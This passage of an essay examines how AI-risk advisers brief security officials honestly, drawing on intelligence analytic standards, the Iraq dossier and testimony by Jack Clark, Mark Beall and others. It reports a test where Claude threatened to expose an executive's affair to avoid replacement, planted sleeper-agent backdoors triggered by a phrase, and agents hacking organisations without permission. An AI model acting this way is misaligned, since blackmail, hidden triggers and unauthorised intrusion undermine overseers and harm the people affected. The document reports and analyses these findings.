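But a researcher can check whether the listener understood the adviser. Before the experiment, she writes down what she fears most, what would cause it, how likely she thinks it is, how many people it could kill and which remedies she thinks would help. The researcher then randomly assigns listeners to different briefings:

- the insider comparison alone
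- the insider comparison with its limits, her forecast and the doubts of other experts
- the warning about terrorists alone
- the warning about a rival alone
- her main fear in one sentence, without a probability
- a long briefing that covers everything she considers relevant

Afterwards each listener answers one set of questions about the adviser's beliefs and another about the listener's own. An official who reports the adviser's view correctly has received an honest briefing, even if he rejects that view. An official who agrees to everything she wants but thinks she is mainly afraid of terrorists has not been briefed honestly.

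Suppose that she puts the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control at 10 percent and through terrorism at 5 percent, both by 2040. The researcher asks listeners to guess these two figures and takes the average of their errors. The numbers here are invented:

| Briefing | Typical guess for loss of control | Typical guess for terrorism | Average error | Support for a licensing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
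| Terrorists alone | 2% | 25% | 14 points | 70% |
| Main fear, no probability | 40% | 5% | 15 points | 45% |
| Insider, with limits and forecast | 12% | 7% | 2 points | 60% |

A campaign manager would choose the first briefing because it wins the most support, but the last one is the most accurate. In this example, the blunt statement does slightly worse than the talk about terrorists because listeners think the expert is far more certain than she is. Real listeners might react quite differently, so someone should run the experiment. The researcher should calculate each person's error before averaging. If half the listeners guess 0 percent and the other half guess 20 percent, their average of 10 percent is exactly right even though every listener is wrong.

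The researcher should also include questions with undisputed answers, such as whether a foreign government sent the agents that broke into Hugging Face, or whether experts agree about the chance of losing control. Anyone who leaves the briefing thinking that experts agree has learned something false, whether he thinks they consider the chance high or low.

She should also ask listeners to make a decision, such as whether to build a closely guarded government system or none at all. If people who heard only about terrorists choose differently from those who had the long briefing, the omission probably mattered. A week later, she could have them write a page for a superior and test what a new reader learns from it. She might add a group that gets help noticing frames, since Baumer, Polletta and colleagues (2015) tried a similar intervention on climate change in *A Simple Intervention to Reduce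 Framing Effects*.

The experiment measures whether the listener understood the adviser, but no questionnaire can establish whether she has good grounds for her fear. Feinberg and Willer's readers also show that a listener can reach the right answer for no good reason, which is why the adviser should have to give reasons.

### From the public to officials

Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public, and officials may react differently. Even voters and students can respond very differently to the same statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares responses to the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in July 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed with it, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates surveyed the following year.

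Officials also start with different ideas about AI than voters do. *UK Compass*, a British survey from December 2025, reports that politicians and other elites talk about AI as a journey, a race or a war. The journey is their most common image, yet accounts for only 2.3 percent of the public's talk about AI. Opening C may therefore sound more natural to politicians than any test on voters would suggest, and they may be less likely to question it.

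The trials by Trippenbach and Social Change Lab also measured willingness to campaign, which an official doesn't need. ControlAI got signatures from about half of the undecided politicians it briefed on extinction, the theme that did worst with the public. A misleading presentation can also sway experts, as it did Boutron's clinicians.

Direct evidence on policymakers is scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of what American policymakers think about AI, a survey of 690 local officials that focused on uses such as self-driving cars. The usual compromise is to test messages on the public and only survey policymakers. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a consultancy report, describes a randomised test of messages on 2,004 British adults but only an ordinary survey of 102 members of Parliament.

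Part of the difficulty is that officials are busy and few, so experiments on them tend to miss all but large effects. If a researcher had split those 102 members into two groups of 51 and given each a different briefing, the groups would have had to differ by about 0.55 standard deviations for her to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. That is a large effect for one briefing. With 400 members of the public in each group, she would have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

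Still, a briefing that seriously misleads people about the adviser's main fear should have a large effect, and she can look for it without a laboratory. At the end of each meeting, she can ask the official what he thinks worries her most and how likely she thinks it is. If ten officials in a row say "terrorists", she knows that her opening misleads them about her main fear, and she is spinning if she keeps using it unchanged.

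## How intelligence services separate tailoring from distortion

The official whom the adviser briefs has probably learned some standards for recasting information. Security ministries have long depended on people who restate what they know for busy readers, and this has gone badly wrong before. The ministries' rules for analysts are therefore a good guide to what the official would accept as honest if he knew everything the adviser knows.

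Intelligence analysts call the official who reads their work a customer. Tailoring means fitting an assessment to the customer's question without altering the judgment.

### An airfield for two readers

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the rules for American analysts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive and has since amended it, first to make the ombuds who hears complaints about bias more independent, and later to require annual training.

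Two of the rules seem to conflict. Analysts must give their customers relevant information, including threats and opportunities for action, but they must not slant an assessment in favour of any audience, cause or policy.

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who helped write US intelligence estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, gives an example of how to tailor advice without distorting it. A briefing officer points to a new airfield on a map and makes three statements: the longest runway is 10,000 feet, the airfield is almost certainly military, and it is possible that the country will lengthen the runways and use them for its strategic forces.

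The first statement is a fact established by photograph. The second is a judgment based on strong but circumstantial evidence, such as all the parked aircraft being military, and Kent thinks this evidence makes it about 90 percent certain. The third has almost no evidence behind it, because the other government may not have decided yet.

Now suppose an air force planner and a diplomat both want to know about the airfield. The analyst can give them quite different briefings:

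| What the directive requires | Tailoring | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the customer | Telling the planner which aircraft could land, and the diplomat how the neighbours may react | Dropping a useful judgment because the reader won't like it |
| Independence from politics | Explaining what the airfield means for each policy under discussion | Raising the odds of longer runways to help the planner's budget |
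| Stated uncertainty | Explaining "almost certainly" to a reader who doesn't know the term | Turning "possible" into "probable" |
| Assumptions separate from evidence | Leaving out how the camera works | Presenting the longer runways as something in the photograph |
| Analysis of alternatives | Spending most time on the explanation that matters most to the reader | Leaving out the chance that the airfield is civilian |

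Under the directive, analysts should also present "all judgments that would be useful to customers" and shouldn't avoid difficult ones to reduce the risk of being wrong. An adviser who leaves out loss of control because she has no figures for it would break this rule.

ODNI adds, under the heading of accuracy, that the message a customer receives should be "the one the analyst intended to send". The experiment on AI briefings proposed earlier would test something similar, namely whether listeners could report what the adviser believed. Much of the rest of ODNI's guidance resembles the five principles for scientists who communicate under uncertainty. But agencies must also check a sample of their analysts' work against the directive, and hardly anyone checks a visiting scientist's work this way.

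The directive also requires the main message to come first. Because its standards are applied to suit the purpose of each assessment, the main message is the main answer to the customer's question. If the official asks which files an AI agent may open, the adviser can start with the files, though Soares might read the rule as support for opening every meeting with extinction.

### "A serious possibility"

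In March 1951, American intelligence officials concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds they had meant. Kent's answer, about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, jolted him, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

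Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. One said about 20 to 80, another said 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. They had argued over the text and agreed on every word without noticing that they disagreed about how likely the danger was. This was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered how many of the others had the same fault.

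Sherman Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that tied five phrases to ranges of odds, with "probable" meaning 75 percent, give or take about 12. They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, and they made a rule against modifying the word. Analysts should give the odds if they could estimate them, and otherwise should not hint at them by adding "serious" or "distinct".

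Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, resisted and accused him of giving language a bogus precision. He conceded that many readers are poets too and won't notice the precision. David Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

Kent gave up on getting everyone to use his chart, but the directive now contains one. An analyst who expresses a likelihood must use a term from one of its two sets:

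| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The chart works only if both writers and readers know it. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found that people understood lexicons based on evidence better than those that American and British intelligence bodies were using. An analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework. Analysts still often write "likely" and "unlikely", so readers can't be sure whether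 those words refer to the chart's ranges.

"Unlikely" is the riskiest term for an AI adviser. The security practitioners surveyed in 2026 gave a median probability of 33 percent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Under the directive, that counts as "unlikely", yet few ministries would ignore a one-in-three chance of it. Kent warned that calling an important 30 percent chance "improbable" would probably sound more negative than the writer intended, and that avoiding this takes a few more words.

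### Words or percentages?

The adviser could avoid the trouble with words by giving a number, but many people in intelligence dislike that. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it didn't condone using percentages to express likelihood. Critics usually worry that a number will make a guess look scientific and lead officials to act on it too readily.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested that worry on 407 national security officials, mostly American officers at or just below the rank of colonel. The officials read about a plan to rescue three hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, that special forces could "very likely" get them out alive if they were there, and that the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians. Others read 65, 80 and 35 percent instead.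 All rated their support for the raid, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

Among 199 officials at Air University, numbers lowered average support for the hostage raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials, at the National War College, also read about a drone strike and aid to local forces. Across all three plans, numbers lowered their support for acting by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is good for the raid but weak for the other two plans. Numbers didn't consistently increase either group's support for acting, the effect critics had feared.

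The words may also have made the raid sound safer than the numbers did. Friedman and his colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16 percent. If these officials did the same, those who read "unlikely" pictured less than half the danger to civilians that those who read "35 percent" did, which would be another reason to give the number.

An official who hears "10 percent" might want to wait for better evidence, even if his adviser thinks waiting is dangerous. She can tell him why, but she shouldn't choose a vaguer phrase to hurry him.

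She also has to come up with the number, and the second experiment gives her reason to be humble about it. The War College officials estimated probabilities for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some used percentages and others used seven standard phrases. Friedman and his colleagues scored each answer by squaring the gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90 percent to a false statement scores 0.81, and someone who gives it 60 percent scores 0.36. The officials who used percentages did 14 percent worse on average than those who used phrases, because they gave extreme estimates more often than their knowledge justified.

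The worst estimators accounted for most of the difference. Among officials who scored better than the median, percentages did no significant harm. Training may help too. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. An adviser with no training in forecasting could at least give a range and recheck any figure close to 0 or 100.

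### Forty-five minutes

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons to support its case for action against Saddam Hussein. Salon (2004) described it as a joint product of the prime minister's office and the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials who turn secret reports into assessments. The committee's assessments normally went only to selected customers, but this one was for a sceptical public. The government wanted the committee's name on it because people would trust the committee more than the prime minister's staff. The dossier was an early example of what Pielke would call stealth issue advocacy.

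The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons "deployable within 45 minutes of an order to use them". The claim drew on the committee's assessment of 9 September. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a later official investigation of the war, that assessment was meant to inform military and other contingency planning, and contained "precautionary judgements" suited to that purpose.

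A commander preparing troops should assume the worst case. If there is a one-in-five chance of nerve gas, every soldier needs a protective suit. But a citizen deciding whether to support a war needs to know that the chance is one in five. The dossier gave the public a judgment meant for commanders without adapting it, so the mistake was partly a failure to tailor.

They also hardened the wording. The dossier introduced the claim with "we judge". The weapons specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff, led by Brian Jones, didn't want to remove the 45-minute claim but thought this wording too strong. They proposed "intelligence suggests", which would have shown readers that the claim came from a report and not from the committee's own judgment. Kent would still have complained, because he disliked "suggests" when writers didn't explain what the evidence was or how reliable it was. But even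 this mild correction wasn't made. The Independent reported that the heads of the Defence Intelligence Staff ignored the specialists' concerns and accepted a decision not to show the specialists new intelligence, much of which the secret service later withdrew.

Readers also couldn't tell which weapons the claim referred to. The Iraq Inquiry points out that an artillery shell filled with mustard gas is a battlefield weapon, while a long-range missile with a biological warhead is a weapon of terror. The dossier called both "weapons of mass destruction" and used "programme" just as loosely. Iraq had a programme to extend the range of one of its missiles, but no programme "in any meaningful sense" to make nuclear weapons.

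People who talk about AI risk do the same when they use "loss of control" for both a brief lapse and a permanent escape. An official who hears evidence for a brief lapse and a forecast of a permanent escape, both called "loss of control", may think the evidence supports both equally.

### What Butler found

No such weapons were found after the invasion, and in 2004 a committee under Lord Butler investigated. *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) describes how Butler's committee compared the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments with the underlying reports, both accepted and rejected, and then studied how the government used the results. Tracing the assessments back in this way took 47 witnesses and access to secret files, so an ordinary reader of the dossier could not have done it.

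The committee concluded that the dossier may have left readers believing there was "fuller and firmer intelligence behind the judgments than was the case" (PBS, 2004). It added that Prime Minister Tony Blair "may have reinforced this impression" by describing the dossier to Parliament as "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Butler called it a "serious weakness" that the dossier left out the intelligence committee's warnings about the limits of what it knew (RFE/RL, 2004). He thought the 45-minute claim shouldn't have appeared in that form. Its inclusion had led people to suspect that the drafters chose it for its "eye-catching character", but the review found no evidence of deliberate distortion (Arms Control Association, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004).

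If that is right, the dossier misled its readers but wasn't necessarily spin. Jones's objections show that some people in the system knew the wording was too strong, but they don't show what the people who approved it believed. A group can produce a misleading document when each member makes one small change and trusts the others to have checked the rest. An AI safety organisation could do the same if a researcher writes "might", an editor shortens the sentence and the person in the meeting says "will".

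The Iraq Inquiry agreed with Butler that it had been a mistake to combine the committee's assessment with the government's case for action. This agreement is less independent than it looks, because Sir John Chilcot, who chaired the Inquiry, had also served on Butler's review. Still, the reasoning is persuasive. An assessor tries not to claim more than the evidence supports, while a minister arranges the same evidence to win an argument. When one document does both, a reader can't tell which of them wrote a given sentence. The Inquiry wanted different people to be responsible for the two jobs. It also found that the dossier had damaged trust in later government statements, especially those based on intelligence that outsiders couldn't verify.

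### Opening A, rewritten

An analyst's supervisor would send back Opening A, "An AI agent on your networks may act against orders, as a compromised insider would." Kent lists "may" as a synonym for "possible", so the official learns only that disobedience is neither certain nor impossible. That understates what agents did in tests in the summer of 2026 and doesn't help the official judge what one would do in his ministry. The sentence also mixes evidence with forecast and mentions no alternatives.

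Suppose the official has asked whether to let AI agents run on his network, and the adviser puts the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control at 10 percent by 2040, as in the earlier invented example. She could say:

> If you let these agents in, I'd treat each one as an insider who could turn against you without being recruited. In a hacking test this July, agents broke into an outside company without their developer's permission. Because they were already taking a hacking test, I can't tell you how often an agent doing office work would disobey. I also think there's about a 10 percent chance that by 2040 people lose control of far more capable systems and a large share of humanity dies. I have low confidence in that figure because nobody has tested such a system. It assumes that developers will build these systems before they can reliably control them, and the danger is much smaller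 if they solve control first. Some researchers think it's tiny anyway, and others would worry first about terrorists using AI. I'd lower my figure if independent testers repeatedly tried and failed to make very capable agents disobey.

This takes a little over a minute. The first paragraph answers his question, and the second gives him a judgment he didn't ask for but could use if his ministry also has a say in what companies may build. She states the probability and her confidence separately because the directive forbids analysts to combine them in the same sentence. Her confidence refers to the evidence behind the probability she gives for the event. A forecaster can be very confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and the official should know that the adviser is much less confident in her 10 percent estimate.

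Unlike the earlier version of A, the last sentence follows the rule that analysts should name the signs that would change their judgment. Naming them gives the official something to watch for after she leaves, and it protects him a little from an adviser whose fear no evidence could reduce.

She departs from the directive in one respect by not using its term for 10 percent, "very unlikely". The official might take that term as permission to forget about the risk. If he works with the directive's table every day, she can give him both the number and the term: "about 10 percent, which your analysts would call very unlikely, but of something that could kill most of us."

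Opening C does worst by these standards because it relies on the unstated assumption that the rival can control its AI. Analysts have to state such an assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. Opening B meets the standards only if the official has asked about terrorists.

### Analysts can't lobby

The comparison with intelligence work has a limit, because the directive bars analysts from advocacy and most outside briefers are free to advocate. A US analyst who told a customer to support a licensing law would be breaking the rules even if everything they said about the danger were accurate, whereas an open advocate could say the same thing honestly.

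She can still separate her assessment from her argument, as the Iraq Inquiry recommended. She probably can't hand the assessment to a different institution, but she can finish it before she starts to argue, and tell the official when she switches, "That's what I think the danger is. Now I'd like to persuade you to support a law." He can then accept her assessment even if he rejects the law.

The argument for the law needs figures too. When General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan in 2009, he told President Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success". As Friedman and colleagues observe, the best prospect may still be a poor one, and McChrystal didn't address in his report whether the improvement would justify the added commitment. An adviser who calls licensing the best way to prevent a catastrophe should also give the official a guess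 at how far it would lower her 10 percent figure, or admit that she doesn't know.

The official's own analysts may treat her as a source. The directive requires them to describe what affects a source's credibility, including access, expertise, motivation and possible bias. She can save them some work by telling him who employs her and whether she has seen the tests herself or only read about them.

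No committee is likely to go through the adviser's files afterwards, and she won't be there when the official passes her figures on. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign government might divide nuclear material it didn't yet have among weapons that didn't yet exist. The analysts included warnings in the text but worried that someone would separate the tables from it, so they also printed a warning in red across the tables, telling readers not to use the numbers for any purpose without it. The adviser can do much the same on the page she leaves with the official by putting her doubts next to the 10 percent.

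## AI briefings to security audiences, tested for honesty

The adviser and her official are invented, but executives, campaigners and ministers have faced the same choices when briefing real security audiences, and some of their words are on record. For each briefing, we can ask whether the speaker conveyed the cause, scale and uncertainty of the danger, and whether a listener could have worked out what worried the speaker most. Occasionally we can also see what a listener concluded. But a transcript doesn't reveal private beliefs. Someone who never mentioned extinction may have hidden a fear of it or had none, so we can often say that a briefing left something out but seldom that it was spin.

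### Jack Clark's two points

On 25 June 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on AI competition with China. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), it would examine how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes". The official transcript, the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records that the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, raised loss of control before any witness had spoken. He played a film clip of what he called a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control, so the witnesses didn't have to introduce the idea.

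Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and its head of policy, said that America can win the race to build powerful AI but that winning isn't enough because "we have to get safety right." He warned that people can misuse AI systems and that the systems can do things their creators never intended.

His example of the second danger was a test in which Anthropic's model, Claude, acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some scenarios, Claude threatened to expose the affair. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested, that the situation was extreme, and that nobody had yet seen this in the real world.

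Clark explained the cause well, describing a system that acted against its developer's intentions with no enemy involved. He was also careful about the uncertainty. But he didn't say how large the harm could be. He called the blackmail "emblematic" of the risk from powerful AI, and a listener who knew only this example might think the worst outcome was an exposed affair. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) added several pages on chips, testing, government purchasing and energy, but mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control.

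Clark called this kind of behaviour an "accident" risk. The term is fair to the developers, who hadn't intended the behaviour, but it leaves out that the system looked for leverage over the person who could stop it. Engineers guard against accidents with safety margins. If a system may work around its supervisors, engineers also have to monitor it as they would an employee they suspect.

Clark ended the example by saying that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." That turned a problem with AI systems into a problem with Chinese ones. The claim that it can be managed at home looks weaker since Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its own models had broken into three organisations, but Clark couldn't have known about that a year earlier.

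### "Should I be worried?"

Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail test. He said he was no expert but was concerned that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data. He asked whether he should be worried and, if not, why not.

Clark told him he shouldn't be, because AI companies "do this safety research and publish it openly", increasingly with government partners. He then said that Americans wouldn't find out if Chinese models behaved the same way, and that severe risks could come from that.

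Dunn asked whether Chinese AI could go into a "sleeper mode", acting one way for six months and then another. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that someone can plant such behaviour in a model, which then seems fine until a trigger phrase sets it off. He added that one of his teams would need about a month to test a single model for it, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

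Dunn had good reason to feel that way, because publishing a fault doesn't fix it. Clark had also told the committee that the blackmail was typical of the risk from powerful AI, which he thought companies could build by late 2026 or early 2027. A more consistent answer would have been that Dunn's bank account was probably safe for now, but that nobody could yet promise the same about the systems Clark expected within two years.

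When Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that does its own research, Clark came closest to explaining how people might lose control. He said you wouldn't want a system to design its successor if it occasionally tries to blackmail you. This is an excellent one-sentence explanation because it shows how a fault could pass from one generation of systems to a more capable one. But he then said "you will lose the race" if America didn't solve such problems.

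### The case against Clark, and for him

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Clark said many helpful things but "constantly pulled back from the brink". He thought Clark shouldn't have used safety testing to reassure anyone. When Representative Ro Khanna asked whether some high-risk systems should face mandatory third-party checks, Clark said it was too early because nobody had agreed on the tests. This frustrated Mowshowitz, who thought the answer should have been "yes".

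The transcript supports Mowshowitz on what Clark left unsaid, but not his further claim that "Anthropic knows it is worse than you know, and hides this information". Nothing at the hearing establishes what the company believes or why it keeps quiet. Mowshowitz himself credits Clark with raising safety early and says he understands the dilemma.

Clark has a good defence. The committee had chosen the subject, and he still used half of his opening to argue that winning wouldn't be enough. In an interview before the hearing, reported in Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), he said America would need to do "a whole pile of other work". He volunteered an embarrassing result about his own company's product and asked for government tests that would cover behaviour like the blackmail. His audience was also suspicious. Representative Ashley Hinson asked how Anthropic managed potential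 conflicts of interest, noting that some of its staff had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, and in the Biden administration.

Clark may have believed what he said. Someone who thinks that a careful country should build powerful AI first, and that American companies can keep it under control, would have given much the same testimony.

This defence explains what Clark led with better than it explains his answer to Dunn. An agenda can justify saying little about a subject nobody has raised, but Dunn had asked about this one. Whether the gap mattered also depends on the decision. A committee deciding whether to restrict chip exports to China might make the same choice with or without a fuller warning. But Khanna asked about checks on domestic systems, and how bad a failure could be is central to deciding whether to make those checks compulsory.

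### Mark Beall's second race

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, told the same committee that America was in two races with China. The first was the familiar contest for economic and military advantage. The second was towards superintelligence, and he called it "humanity against time". He said leading scientists were warning that humans might lose control of very advanced systems.

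Beall used the committee's favourite word, "race", to introduce a danger the committee hadn't called the hearing to discuss. He had also described two races in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, and warned that confusing them "invites catastrophe". This suggests that he hadn't invented a milder worry for Congress.

He did soften some of his wording when he spoke. Beall (2025) was blunter in his written testimony:

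| Subject | Written testimony | Spoken testimony |
|---|---|---|
| What any nation's superintelligence could bring | "an existential crisis" | "a crisis" |
| When such systems are dangerous | "in the wrong hands or without guardrails" | "in the wrong hands and without guardrails" |
| The second race | One that "cannot be won – only survived" | "humanity against time" |
| What to discuss with China | Possibly a treaty, with ways to verify it | Guardrails on superintelligence, if both sides can verify them |

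The change from "or" to "and" mostly affects what is said to cause the danger. With "or", a system that lacks guardrails can be dangerous in anybody's hands, while "and" seems to imply that there must be a bad actor too. But Beall may have misspoken, or the transcript may be wrong, since elsewhere it has him talking about "ship controls" on computer chips.

The spoken version was more accurate in one respect. Beall had written that Nobel laureates in physics and computer science "speak in unison" about existential risk. The laureates don't all agree, and there is no Nobel prize in computer science. At the hearing, he mentioned Nobel laureates in physics and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and didn't say they all agreed.

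Later Beall told Moran that the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors, and he compared the gap between superintelligence and people to the gap between people and snails. A careful listener who also had the written testimony could work out the cause, the scale and Beall's doubts about timing. The listener still wouldn't have a probability or know how to follow both halves of the advice. Beall wanted "deregulation and acceleration" in the first race and great caution in the second, but both depend on many of the same chips and companies. He didn't explain how to speed up one without speeding up the other, which is a weakness in his policy rather than a deception.

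### What the members heard

Several members repeated the witnesses' claims in their own words, so the hearing gives some evidence of what they understood.

Representative Jill Tokuda understood Beall's second race. She said his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats, then asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that everyone would have to contend with. She was out of time and asked for written answers. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), which Clark submitted that September, covers questions from two other representatives but not hers. This doesn't show that he refused to answer.

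Representative Dusty Johnson took almost the opposite message from Beall. "You noted that if we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis," he said, and concluded that "we have got to win." Beall had warned of a crisis if *any* nation developed superintelligence, though he thought it would be worse if a hostile nation did. Johnson then asked about data centres abroad, and Beall answered without correcting Johnson's summary.

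Beall's wording made this mistake easy. People want to win races, so a listener who hears about two of them may try to win both. Beall could have called only the first a race and described the second danger as something no country can control.

Representative Ritchie Torres told Clark that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century, and asked whether the Manhattan Project was a good comparison. Clark replied that private companies had built AI, but that America should follow the project's example in securing energy and computing power. He didn't mention that the winner might be unable to control what it had built. This time the listener introduced Opening C, the warning about a rival's dominance, which a speaker can leave in place just by answering within its terms.

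Representative André Carson also attended. A year later, in an opening statement at another hearing, he recalled that "the stakes of the AI competition with China could not be higher". He had reason to pick that part, since he was introducing another discussion of China, but anyone relying on his summary wouldn't learn about the second race.

Another misunderstanding concerned misuse. Clark told the committee that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek "exhibit the same risks" as American ones without the safeguards. His written testimony was more complicated. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, DeepSeek's updated R1 model scored about 22 out of 100, while one of Anthropic's newest models scored over 80. But R1 did better than Anthropic's latest models on the hardest questions of one test about biological weapons. R1 also refused only 4 of 24 questions on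 weaponization that experts had rated as concerning, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12.

Representative Haley Stevens later wrote to Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, though they had refused about half. Clark repeated the figures in his reply but didn't say that she had misread them. He also told her that R1 didn't have capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks", a qualification he hadn't given the committee when he spoke. The exchange shows how a listener can keep believing in a simple contrast between careful American companies and careless Chinese ones, even when the speaker supplies figures that count against it. The figures don't show that Claude was unsafe, because companies can use safeguards other than refusals.

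Anthropic's emphasis was narrower still in its Senate testimony that December. Chhabra (2025) told senators that if they remembered only one point, it should be that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China's ruling party close the gap in AI. Telling listeners which point matters most is clear, but it makes them less likely to remember anything else.

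Other people's accounts could also narrow Beall's message. An article published by Rep. Min's office describes a gathering at which someone asked a panel whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The article reports Beall's warning that America could lose its competitive edge. He may have said more, but a reader of the article would think he worried only about the first race.

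### Safety becomes security

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the name of the government body that tests advanced AI models from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The change would have been hard to express in German, which uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security.

The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence and national security bodies. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work wouldn't change, and that the new focus would protect people from those who wanted to use AI against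 Britain's institutions and way of life.

In his Munich speech, Kyle said that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from malicious people, and that nobody yet knew their full extent. He warned that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. He therefore kept the cause of the risk, gave a fair idea of its scale and admitted the uncertainty, so his security audience could easily understand his concern. Somebody who read only the announcement would think his concern was misuse.

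The renaming therefore doesn't show that the government had dropped loss of control as a concern. The institute later funded research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The new name may still matter, because far more officials will see it than will read the speech. An official who receives a report from a "security" institute may expect it to identify an attacker. If there isn't one, the institute can prevent the misunderstanding by saying so on the first page.

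The change removed some harms from the institute's focus. A biased system that wrongly denies people benefits, for example, can do serious harm without threatening national security. Whether another public body should deal with that is a policy question, and Kyle was open about the institute's choice. An official would be misled only if he assumed that an institute for the most serious AI risks still covered everything its old name suggested.

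### A booklet with three opinions

The briefing booklet that the Federation of American Scientists published in May 2026 covers material that a five-minute statement leaves out. It describes three views of AI. The first is that AI is mostly hype and its present limits will persist. The second is that it could become superintelligent and hard to control. The third is that it is a powerful but normal technology that institutions will adopt over decades. The booklet then explains how people with each view would respond to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

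This conveys the disagreement well. An official learns that some people fear losing control of AI, that the systems themselves would be the cause, and that some serious people reject this fear. The booklet is vaguer about the scale of the risk. It says that AI far more capable than humans "could pose risks at a global scale", which could also describe a financial crisis, and it doesn't tell the official that some experts are thinking of extinction.

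The booklet's main example also returns the reader's attention to misuse. It shows how AI can help people who already intend harm to find weaknesses and write attack software, and how the damage can spread through connected systems. A second example, with no attacker, would have shown how the booklet's framework applies to loss of control. The threat would be an AI agent that acts against orders, the vulnerability would be a network that gives it wide access, and the consequences would range from lost files to mass death in the case of far more capable systems.

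The booklet tries to find policies that make sense on all three views, such as better testing, and early-warning indicators that track how long AI can work alone and how much it contributes to AI research. It also warns that having a human in the loop means little if that person can't exercise judgment. These proposals are sensible, but the approach excludes any policy that makes sense only if superintelligence is likely, such as a ban. The booklet says that people with that view might want a "revolutionary regulatory approach" but doesn't describe one. An endnote links to a public statement calling for a prohibition, but few busy officials will follow the link.

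Among other questions, it suggests asking an adviser what evidence would change her mind about a risk, and whether she expects that evidence in time to act. These two questions may be its most useful contribution. The second is hard to answer for anyone who fears loss of control, because the clearest evidence might be the disaster itself. If she tells the official that, he will at least know why she wants him to act on a forecast.

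### Lunch with the G7

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, for lunch in Évian. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said people and democratic institutions, not just the companies building AI, should shape its future. He wanted an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks.

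Altman didn't name any of those risks in the remarks that Capacity quotes. A leader who heard only those words could support the forum without knowing whether it was meant to prevent fraud or extinction. His statement resembles the joint letter about "unacceptable risks" that CeSIA declined to sign in this respect.

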